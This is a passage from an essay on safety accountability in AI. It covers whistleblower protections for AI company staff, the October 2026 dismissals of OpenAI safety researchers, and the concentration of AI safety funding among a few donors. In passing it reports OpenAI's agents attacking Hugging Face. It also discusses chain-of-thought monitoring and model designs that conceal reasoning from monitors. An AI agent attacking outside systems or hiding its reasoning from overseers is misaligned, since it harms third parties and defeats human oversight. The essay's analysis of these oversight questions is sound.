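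Bostrom received a great deal of moral criticism. Oxford also removed him from office temporarily. He lost the directorship permanently when the institute closed, and everyone else there lost their jobs too. Whether his permanent loss of the directorship was partly a sanction depends on Oxford's motives. At Manifest, critics called for people to be excluded, and the organisers refused.

Nobody censored Bostrom's work. He published a new book, *Deep Utopia*, in the spring of 2024 and his paper on the timing of superintelligence two years later. The ban on contacting his colleagues did restrict what he could say to them, but Oxford imposed it as part of an inquiry and lifted it afterwards.

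An inquiry can frighten other researchers even if it clears the person investigated. Seven months passed between Bostrom's apology and Oxford's finding. Bostrom was a famous professor, but for a junior researcher on a two-year contract, the same wait would have taken up more than a quarter of the contract. Universities could reduce this fear by setting a deadline for such inquiries and publishing the reasons for their findings, so that other researchers know which conduct was investigated and which opinions were not.

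## AI company staff who speak out

Holding an AI company accountable often depends on what its employees say. Outsiders can't question a company about a danger they haven't heard of, and the people who notice the danger first usually work there. But an employee who describes it may reveal a trade secret or help someone steal a model, and her colleagues may stop speaking freely in front of her. Her freedom to speak therefore has to be weighed against the confidentiality, security and loyalty that her employer expects.

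### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

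The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

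OpenAI's staff had good reason to be afraid because the company had put its threat in writing, even though it never carried it out, whereas no funder had threatened the penalty that Cremer and Kemp's colleagues feared. The promise not to criticise OpenAI protected only the company's reputation. A separate duty of confidentiality already covered its secrets, so OpenAI could drop the promise without exposing them.

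On 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company should not forbid criticism about risks or punish critics by withholding money they have earned. It should give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation. It should let them raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after the other channels have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

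The last principle is the most demanding for employers, because each employee would judge for herself whether the other channels had failed. In a large company this makes the unilateralist's curse severe. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that somebody does is 63%. The signatories partly allowed for this by agreeing that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it first.

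OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements in 2024. Some departing staff still complained of other limits. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024 and gave limits on publishing as one reason, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

### What the law protects

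American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company may be able to release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception among the states. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law specifically for AI companies, and Congress is considering another. The EU's general directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

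| Law | People covered | Concerns covered | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security lapses, breaches of federal law | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
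| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public |

Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The law requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

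Suppose an engineer in California helps build an AI agent that customers will leave running unattended. She is almost sure that it will break into hospital networks and that about 40 patients will die. Her managers disagree, and she knows of no law against the release. If she warns the attorney general, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because she builds the product and isn't responsible for assessing its risks, and because 40 deaths are too few. A colleague on the safety team who sees a 5% chance of an attack that kills 500 people has a better claim to protection, even though the expected death toll is only 25. He would still need a court to accept that a 5% chance is a serious enough risk.

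An employee may also have an easier route under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company skipped a test it promised in its framework, it has broken the law, and the employee can report this without estimating how many people will die.

Under the federal bill, the engineer could tell a federal agency or a member of Congress if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to respond properly. Her job and the exact number of deaths would not matter. The word "specific" would probably exclude an employee who thinks that AI in general may kill everyone but can't point to a particular model or failure.

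An employee of a Californian AI company could report anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online channel in November 2025. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a release that is lawful in California may be unlawful in the EU. But she would find it hard to use European law to get her job back from a Californian employer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. Neither of the American measures specifically protects an employee who goes to a journalist or a third-party evaluator.

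Congress may not pass the bill soon. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to rush it through by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies but have not settled on an approach to AI policy.

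A federal law could also leave Californian staff worse off. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI systems, would bring state safety laws like California's SB 53 under federal control. If Congress replaced SB 53 without copying its protections for employees, Californian staff would lose the only such protections now in force in the United States that are written for AI companies.

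### Resigning in order to speak

Many employees have resigned, which avoids the question of what they may say at work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Later that month David Robinson, of OpenAI's safety systems team, quit and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

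According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast. Mowshowitz also reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has released interviews in which current and former employees of AI companies give their personal views on existential risk. Most of them are former employees, which Mowshowitz blames on cultural pressure to keep quiet and, especially at Anthropic, the difficulty of getting permission.

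The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many, since people who agree to talk on camera are probably more worried than their colleagues. A resignation is more persuasive than an interview because the speaker gives up a salary, but it also ends their inside access. Coxon can describe what Anthropic was doing in September 2026, but he won't see what it does next year, and the company now employs one fewer worried person.

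### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and publicly criticised the industry while there. On 10 September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees, whom the press identified as Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

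They had been arguing inside the company about how to monitor its models. Modern AI models usually write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Some new designs would let models reason for longer while writing less down. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for a leak.

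*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent him disappearing messages on the Signal app. A week later, OpenAI summoned them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

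Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the third-party evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and says he had permission and removed company secrets first.

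Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies, says the executive had given her access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes.

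OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints. They said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the open letter described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They did not describe the further breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

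### Judging an unexplained dismissal

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, although all three lost their jobs at the same time. Wang says OpenAI fired her over her access to the email, yet a company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with that access, which supports Wiblin's view. But an inquiry into one leak can uncover several unrelated breaches. Employers also often dismiss people at once so that nobody can warn the others or delete evidence.

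Other facts suggest that public criticism alone did not get people fired. By the three researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to slow AI development. OpenAI's investigators also questioned more people than the three the company dismissed. These facts don't rule out retaliation, because Korbak and Balesni did much more than sign a petition. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule against them while ignoring it for less troublesome staff. Checking this would require comparing their treatment with that of other employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders.

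In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers, and that the company was really punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In both cases OpenAI's stated reason is disputed, and outsiders could not see the evidence.

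Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove to a court, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Alleging a breach of trust without explaining it would not meet that standard. But the three employees would first have to show that their warnings inside OpenAI concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected warnings.

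Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, because the remaining staff, like onlookers in Bostrom's case, can't tell which conduct to avoid. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI can't remove this fear just by expressing support for open debate, because it would say the same thing if it were insincere. OpenAI could do more by letting an independent lawyer read the file and say publicly whether the evidence justified dismissal. This would keep the details private, and the three researchers could agree to it if they are confident of their account.

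Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them.

### Secrets and warnings

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. Competitors could copy a valuable technique without paying for the research, and thieves who learn how a company runs its models may find them easier to steal. Spying is a plausible threat. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

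A leak can also make AI less safe. If a company learns that a rival has gained an advantage by hiding its model's reasoning, it may do the same. Korbak and colleagues say that the Information article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. So they had a safety reason as well as a contractual one to keep the design secret.

Disappearing messages can help or harm security. Korbak calls them basic good practice, since a phone thief can't read deleted messages. But an employer investigating a leak can't read them either, and deletion destroys evidence that might have cleared the employee. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. An approved app that kept encrypted records, which investigators could open only for a stated reason, would have served both sides better.

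Staff can reply that secrecy leaves the company to judge its own conduct. Its managers know about the danger but have products to sell, while regulators, who have no stake in the product, may know nothing about the danger. Wiblin adds that pressure from staff can work faster than legislation because AI companies fear losing people who are hard to replace. Senior researchers therefore have more influence than most employees. A contractor whom the company could replace in a week has much less, and needs legal protection more.

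Much of what staff want to say would not reveal company secrets. Balesni's estimate of the risk of extinction revealed nothing to competitors about OpenAI's designs, and neither did O'Callahan's reason for leaving Google. Speaking out conflicts with confidentiality when the evidence of danger is itself secret, as it may be when a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

### Where to take a concern

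Reporting inside the company is quick and keeps information confidential, but the managers who receive a warning may be the ones who want to ignore it. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on records of the attack and said the system raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The test was easy because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but it suggests that acting on the employees' warning might have helped.

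A committee that doesn't answer to those executives is a better place to report concerns. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety across the company. Even there, anonymity may not protect a member of a small team, because if only five people knew about a flaw, whoever reported it must be one of them.

A regulator can demand documents and has nothing to lose if a product is late. It also needs the power to act on the evidence and staff who understand it. California's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of SB 53 but can't use the law to stop a release that complies with it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports, which should show whether anyone is using the reporting channel.

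An outside group that a company has agreed its staff can report to, such as METR, can often understand technical evidence sooner than a government office. But it can't compel the company to do anything, and it depends on the company for access. In October Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and said that its employees should share information with them. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would cut METR off, but OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

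Clear rules would make this channel safer. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The rules could list whom staff may contact, which apps they may use and what subjects they may discuss. An employee would then know when she was taking a risk, and a company that dismissed her could point to the rule she had broken. Setting out the rules would take little effort and would not require anyone to reveal a secret.

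The list of subjects is hard to settle. Anthropic's rule excludes model architectures because the company considers the risk of leaks too high. That is understandable, but Balesni and Korbak's concern was about architectures. Staff could still describe what a design does without explaining how it works. They might tell METR, for example, that monitors caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in the old model but only 50% in the new one. If METR doubted the figures, one or two of its researchers could examine the design on the company's premises without taking copies away. They might still leak what they had learned, but the company would have agreed to the risk and would know who had seen the design.

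## Dependence on a few donors: the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

People who leave AI companies over safety often look for work at non-profits, where managers have no product to ship, but those non-profits depend on donors. Since about 2015, much of the money for work on existential risk has come from a handful of very rich people. In 2022, one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, was found to have been giving away other people's money.

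### The Future Fund's nine months

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, or about half a million dollars each. By September it had awarded $160 million.

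In early November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. Billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November. They wrote in an open letter that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

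Some grantees had hired people, counting on promised grants that would now not be paid. Others had received their money and learned that they might have to give it back, even if they had spent it in good faith on salaries. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover gifts that it made while insolvent in the two years before it failed, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. The Future Fund had existed for nine months, so all its grants fell within that period.

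Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received in 2022 from FTX and the FTX Foundation. The Alignment Research Center, from which the evaluator METR later split off, decided to return its $1.25 million without waiting for a lawsuit. FTX's lawyers went to court to obtain records of $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety. They also sought almost $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, whose Berkeley venue hosted the Manifest conference.

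The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future. Fortune reports that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were put on hold, and that ProPublica promised its staff that it would continue the work with other resources. It could do so because it had many other donors, unlike a three-person research group that depends on one grant.

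Open Philanthropy, the field's other big funder, invited applications from grantees who had lost their Future Fund money. But it also paused most new longtermist commitments for a time and then became more selective. The fortune behind it was largely in technology shares, which had fallen steeply that year, so the field's two largest sources of money shrank at the same time.

### What the warnings could have prevented

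Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists, including William MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018. A group of senior staff had left Alameda that spring after a dispute over how he ran it. They complained of recklessness and dishonesty, but not of theft from FTX's customers, since FTX did not exist until 2019. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud.

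No one could therefore have known from the warnings that the Future Fund would be spending stolen money, but the warnings were a good reason to depend less on Bankman-Fried. People who had heard them could have passed them on to prospective grantees, or thought harder before vouching for him. The fund's staff could also have insisted that he move the first year's money into a separate foundation before they promised it to anyone. The money would still have been stolen, and the bankruptcy lawyers might still have pursued it. But the transfer would have shown that the money was there, and a refusal would have been a further warning sign.

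FTX's investors also missed the fraud, though they were much better placed to discover it because they could demand accounts before putting in hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be unfair to expect a small grantmaking team to audit an exchange, but the overlapping roles are fairer to criticise. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill, who advised it, were also trustees of Effective Ventures, a large recipient of FTX money. Two of the trustees responsible for asking whether the charity relied too heavily on one donor were therefore also working for that donor.

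### How large Open Philanthropy became

Open Philanthropy's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff find and investigate possible grants. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it wanted to work for more donors.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) quickly became the main grantmaker for work on extreme risks from AI, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its spending on technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure is nearly half of what it had given to the whole field of AI risk up to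 2023. Its exact share of the field's money is uncertain because some donors give privately, but no other grantmaker has supported so much of the field for so long.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors make its sources of money more varied, but they add less variety in judgement about what to fund, since the same staff advise on all of it.

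A single decision at this scale can greatly change an area's budget. Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million in 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates work on global health. In July it raised the figure to $1 billion. A commenter on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested also funding other evaluators that judge charities differently, which could help charities that GiveWell rejects.

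In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas, including research on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally, and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. It also stopped funding much of the rationalist community, the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that he and Tuna had limited time and energy, and that every controversial grant gave them one more thing to defend. He did not claim that the work had become less valuable. Lightcone, which also runs the LessWrong forum, lost Good Ventures' funding and appealed to the public for $3 million to get through the following year.

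Moskovitz and Tuna were entitled to make this decision, since it was their money and they faced the criticism. But a grantee could have met every goal it had agreed with Open Philanthropy's staff and still lost its funding, because the staff only advised the donors, who made the final decision.

### Influence without orders

A dominant donor can influence a field for years by choosing whom to train. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some are at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. The 2019 grant affected who was available for these employers to hire, although Open Philanthropy didn't tell them whom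 to choose.

Campos and Schiff also describe a change of outlook. The early field took many of its ideas from MIRI, which thought that making AI safe was extremely hard and that AI's abilities might improve suddenly. The people who became influential around 2015, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, expected more gradual progress and favoured working closely with AI companies. Researchers who shared that outlook had a well-funded patron and could hire assistants, who would become the next mentors.

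Such a donor rarely gets outside evidence that could correct a mistake. Someone who pays for malaria nets can count malaria deaths, but someone trying to prevent extinction has no comparable measure. Campos and Schiff point out that grantmakers have to use indirect signs of success, which depend on what they already believe. Coefficient Giving's letter mentions MATS alumni at big AI companies as a sign that the early grant succeeded. A donor who thought those companies were the main source of danger would see the same jobs as a sign that it failed.

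Applicants also try to guess what the donor likes. Suppose a researcher has six good ideas and thinks two would appeal to the only foundation likely to pay her. She'll probably propose one of those two. If everybody does this, the foundation will receive proposals that match its views and may conclude that the field agrees with it. Written criteria would reduce the guessing, though some applicants would then change their work to fit them.

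Social ties can matter even when everyone discloses them. According to a footnote in Coefficient Giving's letter, the chief executive's wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. MATS had been successful for years by then, so the relationship can't explain its early grants, but it is a conflict of interest for any future ones. When Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

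Campos and Schiff summarise critics of that grant as saying it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. These two defences are in tension, because a company that can easily replace $30 million has little reason to obey the donor. Any influence probably came from the OpenAI board seat that Karnofsky took as part of the arrangement and left in 2021.

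In a small field, references matter too. A grantmaker who gets an application on an obscure technical question may know only three or four people who can judge it. If one of them has quarrelled with the applicant, his opinion can lose her the grant, and the next funder may well ask the same person. Some of Cremer's colleagues feared donors, but even an applicant who doesn't has reason to be careful about contradicting a potential referee.

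### A study of the field's culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the information scientist Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They analysed the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the ideas through a campus group, choose a job on the advice of people in the community, and then read and write research on its forums.

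Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Bankman-Fried's money had prompted the study. She wanted to know what would happen when a tight-knit community suddenly got so much money. Some of the Future Fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. According to Ahmed, the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

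This supports the claim that money can draw outsiders towards a donor's questions without converting them to his philosophy. It is weaker evidence that the donor made the community what it is. In 2022, Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. The Future Fund did dissolve, but in 2024 she found that the community was bigger than ever. Open Philanthropy's support must have helped, and presumably so did ChatGPT, which made many more people worry about AI.

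Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. Several papers in the issue had struggled to get published elsewhere. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, said that earlier reviewers had in effect told authors not to name power, or had found their work too negative about the community. So the authors reviewed one another's papers for the special issue. That is an understandable response to unfriendly reviewers, and AI safety researchers could give the same reason for posting their work on their own forums.

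### What universities would not pay for

Defenders of concentrated funding can fairly argue that few others would have paid for this work. The computer scientist David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that for years most academics considered research on aligning AI with human values "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another AI researcher, compares the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The article adds that US federal agencies still have little interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy began funding alignment research in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and gave its early grantees considerable freedom. More recently, its biosecurity staff have worked on the danger of mirror bacteria, which few funders had considered.

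Coefficient Giving's account of its own record is not independent evidence, since a donor writing an annual letter will choose examples that went well. But the timing of its grants is documented, and some of the people it funded early are now prominent in a field that governments take seriously.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that ordinary academic science is badly suited to studying existential risk. He compares research to a search for solutions across a landscape. Scientists in a "cold" search work methodically through the area close to what they already believe, while those in a "hot" search jump to distant possibilities. His argument is philosophical, supported by history and simple models of scientific communities rather than a survey of grants.

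Currie thinks academic careers encourage cold searches. Peers decide who gets money, and they tend to favour projects whose value they already recognise. Applicants have to say in advance what they will find out. Scientists who run large laboratories have junior colleagues' jobs to protect as well as their own. Only 3 or 4% of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so few can risk an eccentric project. Cold searches work well for many problems, but Currie thinks they are a poor way to study existential risks from new technology, because such events are unprecedented and scientists can't simply extend what they know about earlier cases.

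A single donor can be better at funding unusual proposals. If such a proposal has an even chance of pleasing any given expert, a panel that needs four of its five members in favour will fund it about 19% of the time, whereas a grantmaker who decides alone will fund it half the time. But a scientist whom that grantmaker rejects may have no other funder to apply to, while one rejected by a panel can often try another agency.

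Currie's argument also gives a reason to worry about one donor paying for most of a field. He points out that a community can explore widely even if each member is cautious, provided that they start from different places. He cites a model by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who see less of one another's results take longer to settle on one option, and so are less likely to abandon a good one too early. AI safety researchers read the same forums and often apply to the same foundation. A donor who made adventurous choices ten years ago can still end up with a field in which nearly everyone pursues similar ideas. In a later chapter, Currie accordingly calls for a pluralistic science of existential risk that draws on many disciplines.

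Growth may also make a donor more cautious. In its letter, Coefficient Giving predicts a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" to avoid risk as it works with more donors, but hopes to keep making strange-looking bets. Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 suggests that this will be hard, because those areas were among the strangest.

The speed of funding also depends on the donor. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its grants in 2025 after simplifying its approvals, which few government agencies could have done. But according to the same letter, the team had started slowly in 2024. Many researchers have to wait when the largest funder is slow.

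### Fortunes made from AI

Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new donors. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has matched some of its employees' donations of shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*. At that price, a founder with 1% of the company would have $3.8 billion. Giving away 80% of that over ten years would come to about $300 million a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. But these pledges could lose their value if Anthropic's shares collapsed, as the Future Fund's promises to its grantees did when FTX failed.

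The OpenAI Foundation is even richer. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. It also controls the company. If the foundation funded a researcher who concluded that OpenAI should stop training new models for two years, following that advice could wipe out much of the foundation's wealth.

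Safety donors have had ties to AI companies for years. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has supported several existential risk institutes, were early investors in Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million in the company, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion and put the money towards repaying customers. But Moskovitz's first fortune came from Facebook and Tallinn's from Skype, so neither owed his wealth mainly to AI.

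The new money will probably diversify funding in some ways. Hundreds of employees deciding separately could fund subjects that Good Ventures dropped, and some of them disagree strongly with their employers. Still, most people who chose to work at Anthropic believe that careful companies should build advanced AI, so they may be more willing to fund better tests of AI models than a campaign to ban them. Nobody has enough data on their giving yet to know whether this is true.

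Many new donors will also ask for advice, and there are few advisers. Longview Philanthropy has directed over $140 million to longtermist causes on behalf of rich donors, but its own funding comes mainly from Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. If twenty donors follow one adviser, an applicant the adviser dislikes is not much better off than when there were few donors.

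A founder can reduce the conflict of interest by selling shares and putting the cash into a foundation that he doesn't run. Its staff could then support work that might hurt the company without hurting the foundation. He would give up any later rise in the share price, which could be large, and he might dislike what the staff funded.

### Protecting grantees from their donors

The political scientist Daniel Drezner thinks rich eccentrics have so much influence over existential risk research because hardly anyone else pays for it. He wants established foundations to fund it too, so that scholars don't have to turn to plutocrats or avoid "speaking truth to money". Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders, as Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* summarises.

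Suppose an institute has one donor, who has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If four donors each gave a quarter of the funding and had the same chance of leaving, the average loss would be the same, but the chance of losing everything would fall from 10% to 0.01%. The chance of losing at least half would be about 5%. This assumes that the donors leave for unrelated reasons. If all four own shares in AI companies, one crash could make them all leave, much as crypto and technology shares fell together in 2022.

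Multi-year grants give staff time to find other money when a donor leaves. They help much less if the donor pays in instalments, as ProPublica learned. A foundation that intends to pay for three years could put the whole sum into a separate account at the start, reserved for that grant. It could no longer stop paying a grantee who did bad work, so the agreement would need to define failure, and an outsider should judge whether it has occurred.

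An endowment offers the most security, but it is expensive. An institute that spends $5 million a year and draws 4% from its investments needs $125 million. A donor who expects superintelligence within ten years will strongly dislike this arrangement, because the institute would have spent only $50 million by then and most of the money would still be invested. He might accept a smaller fund that could keep the institute running for two years after its grants ended. That would cost $10 million and give a director time to replace a donor she had offended.

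The Future Fund tried regranting, which gives individuals their own grant budgets. This spreads decisions among more people without requiring new donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund, where regrantors decide independently, everything is public and grants can arrive within days. It also lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants of $5,000 to $200,000 but was in a transition that might delay them. These funds suit individuals and new projects but can't replace a donor who pays forty salaries. Regranting also carries the risk that whoever chooses the regrantors may choose friends.

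Governments have the money to support whole institutes, and the public has an interest in preventing human extinction. Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, though Anthropic and Amazon were among the contributors. Public grants would bring back some of the caution that Currie describes, and a new government could cancel them. The grants would be most useful for researchers whose conclusions might annoy AI companies and the people who got rich from them, as long as officials weren't relying on those companies for economic growth.

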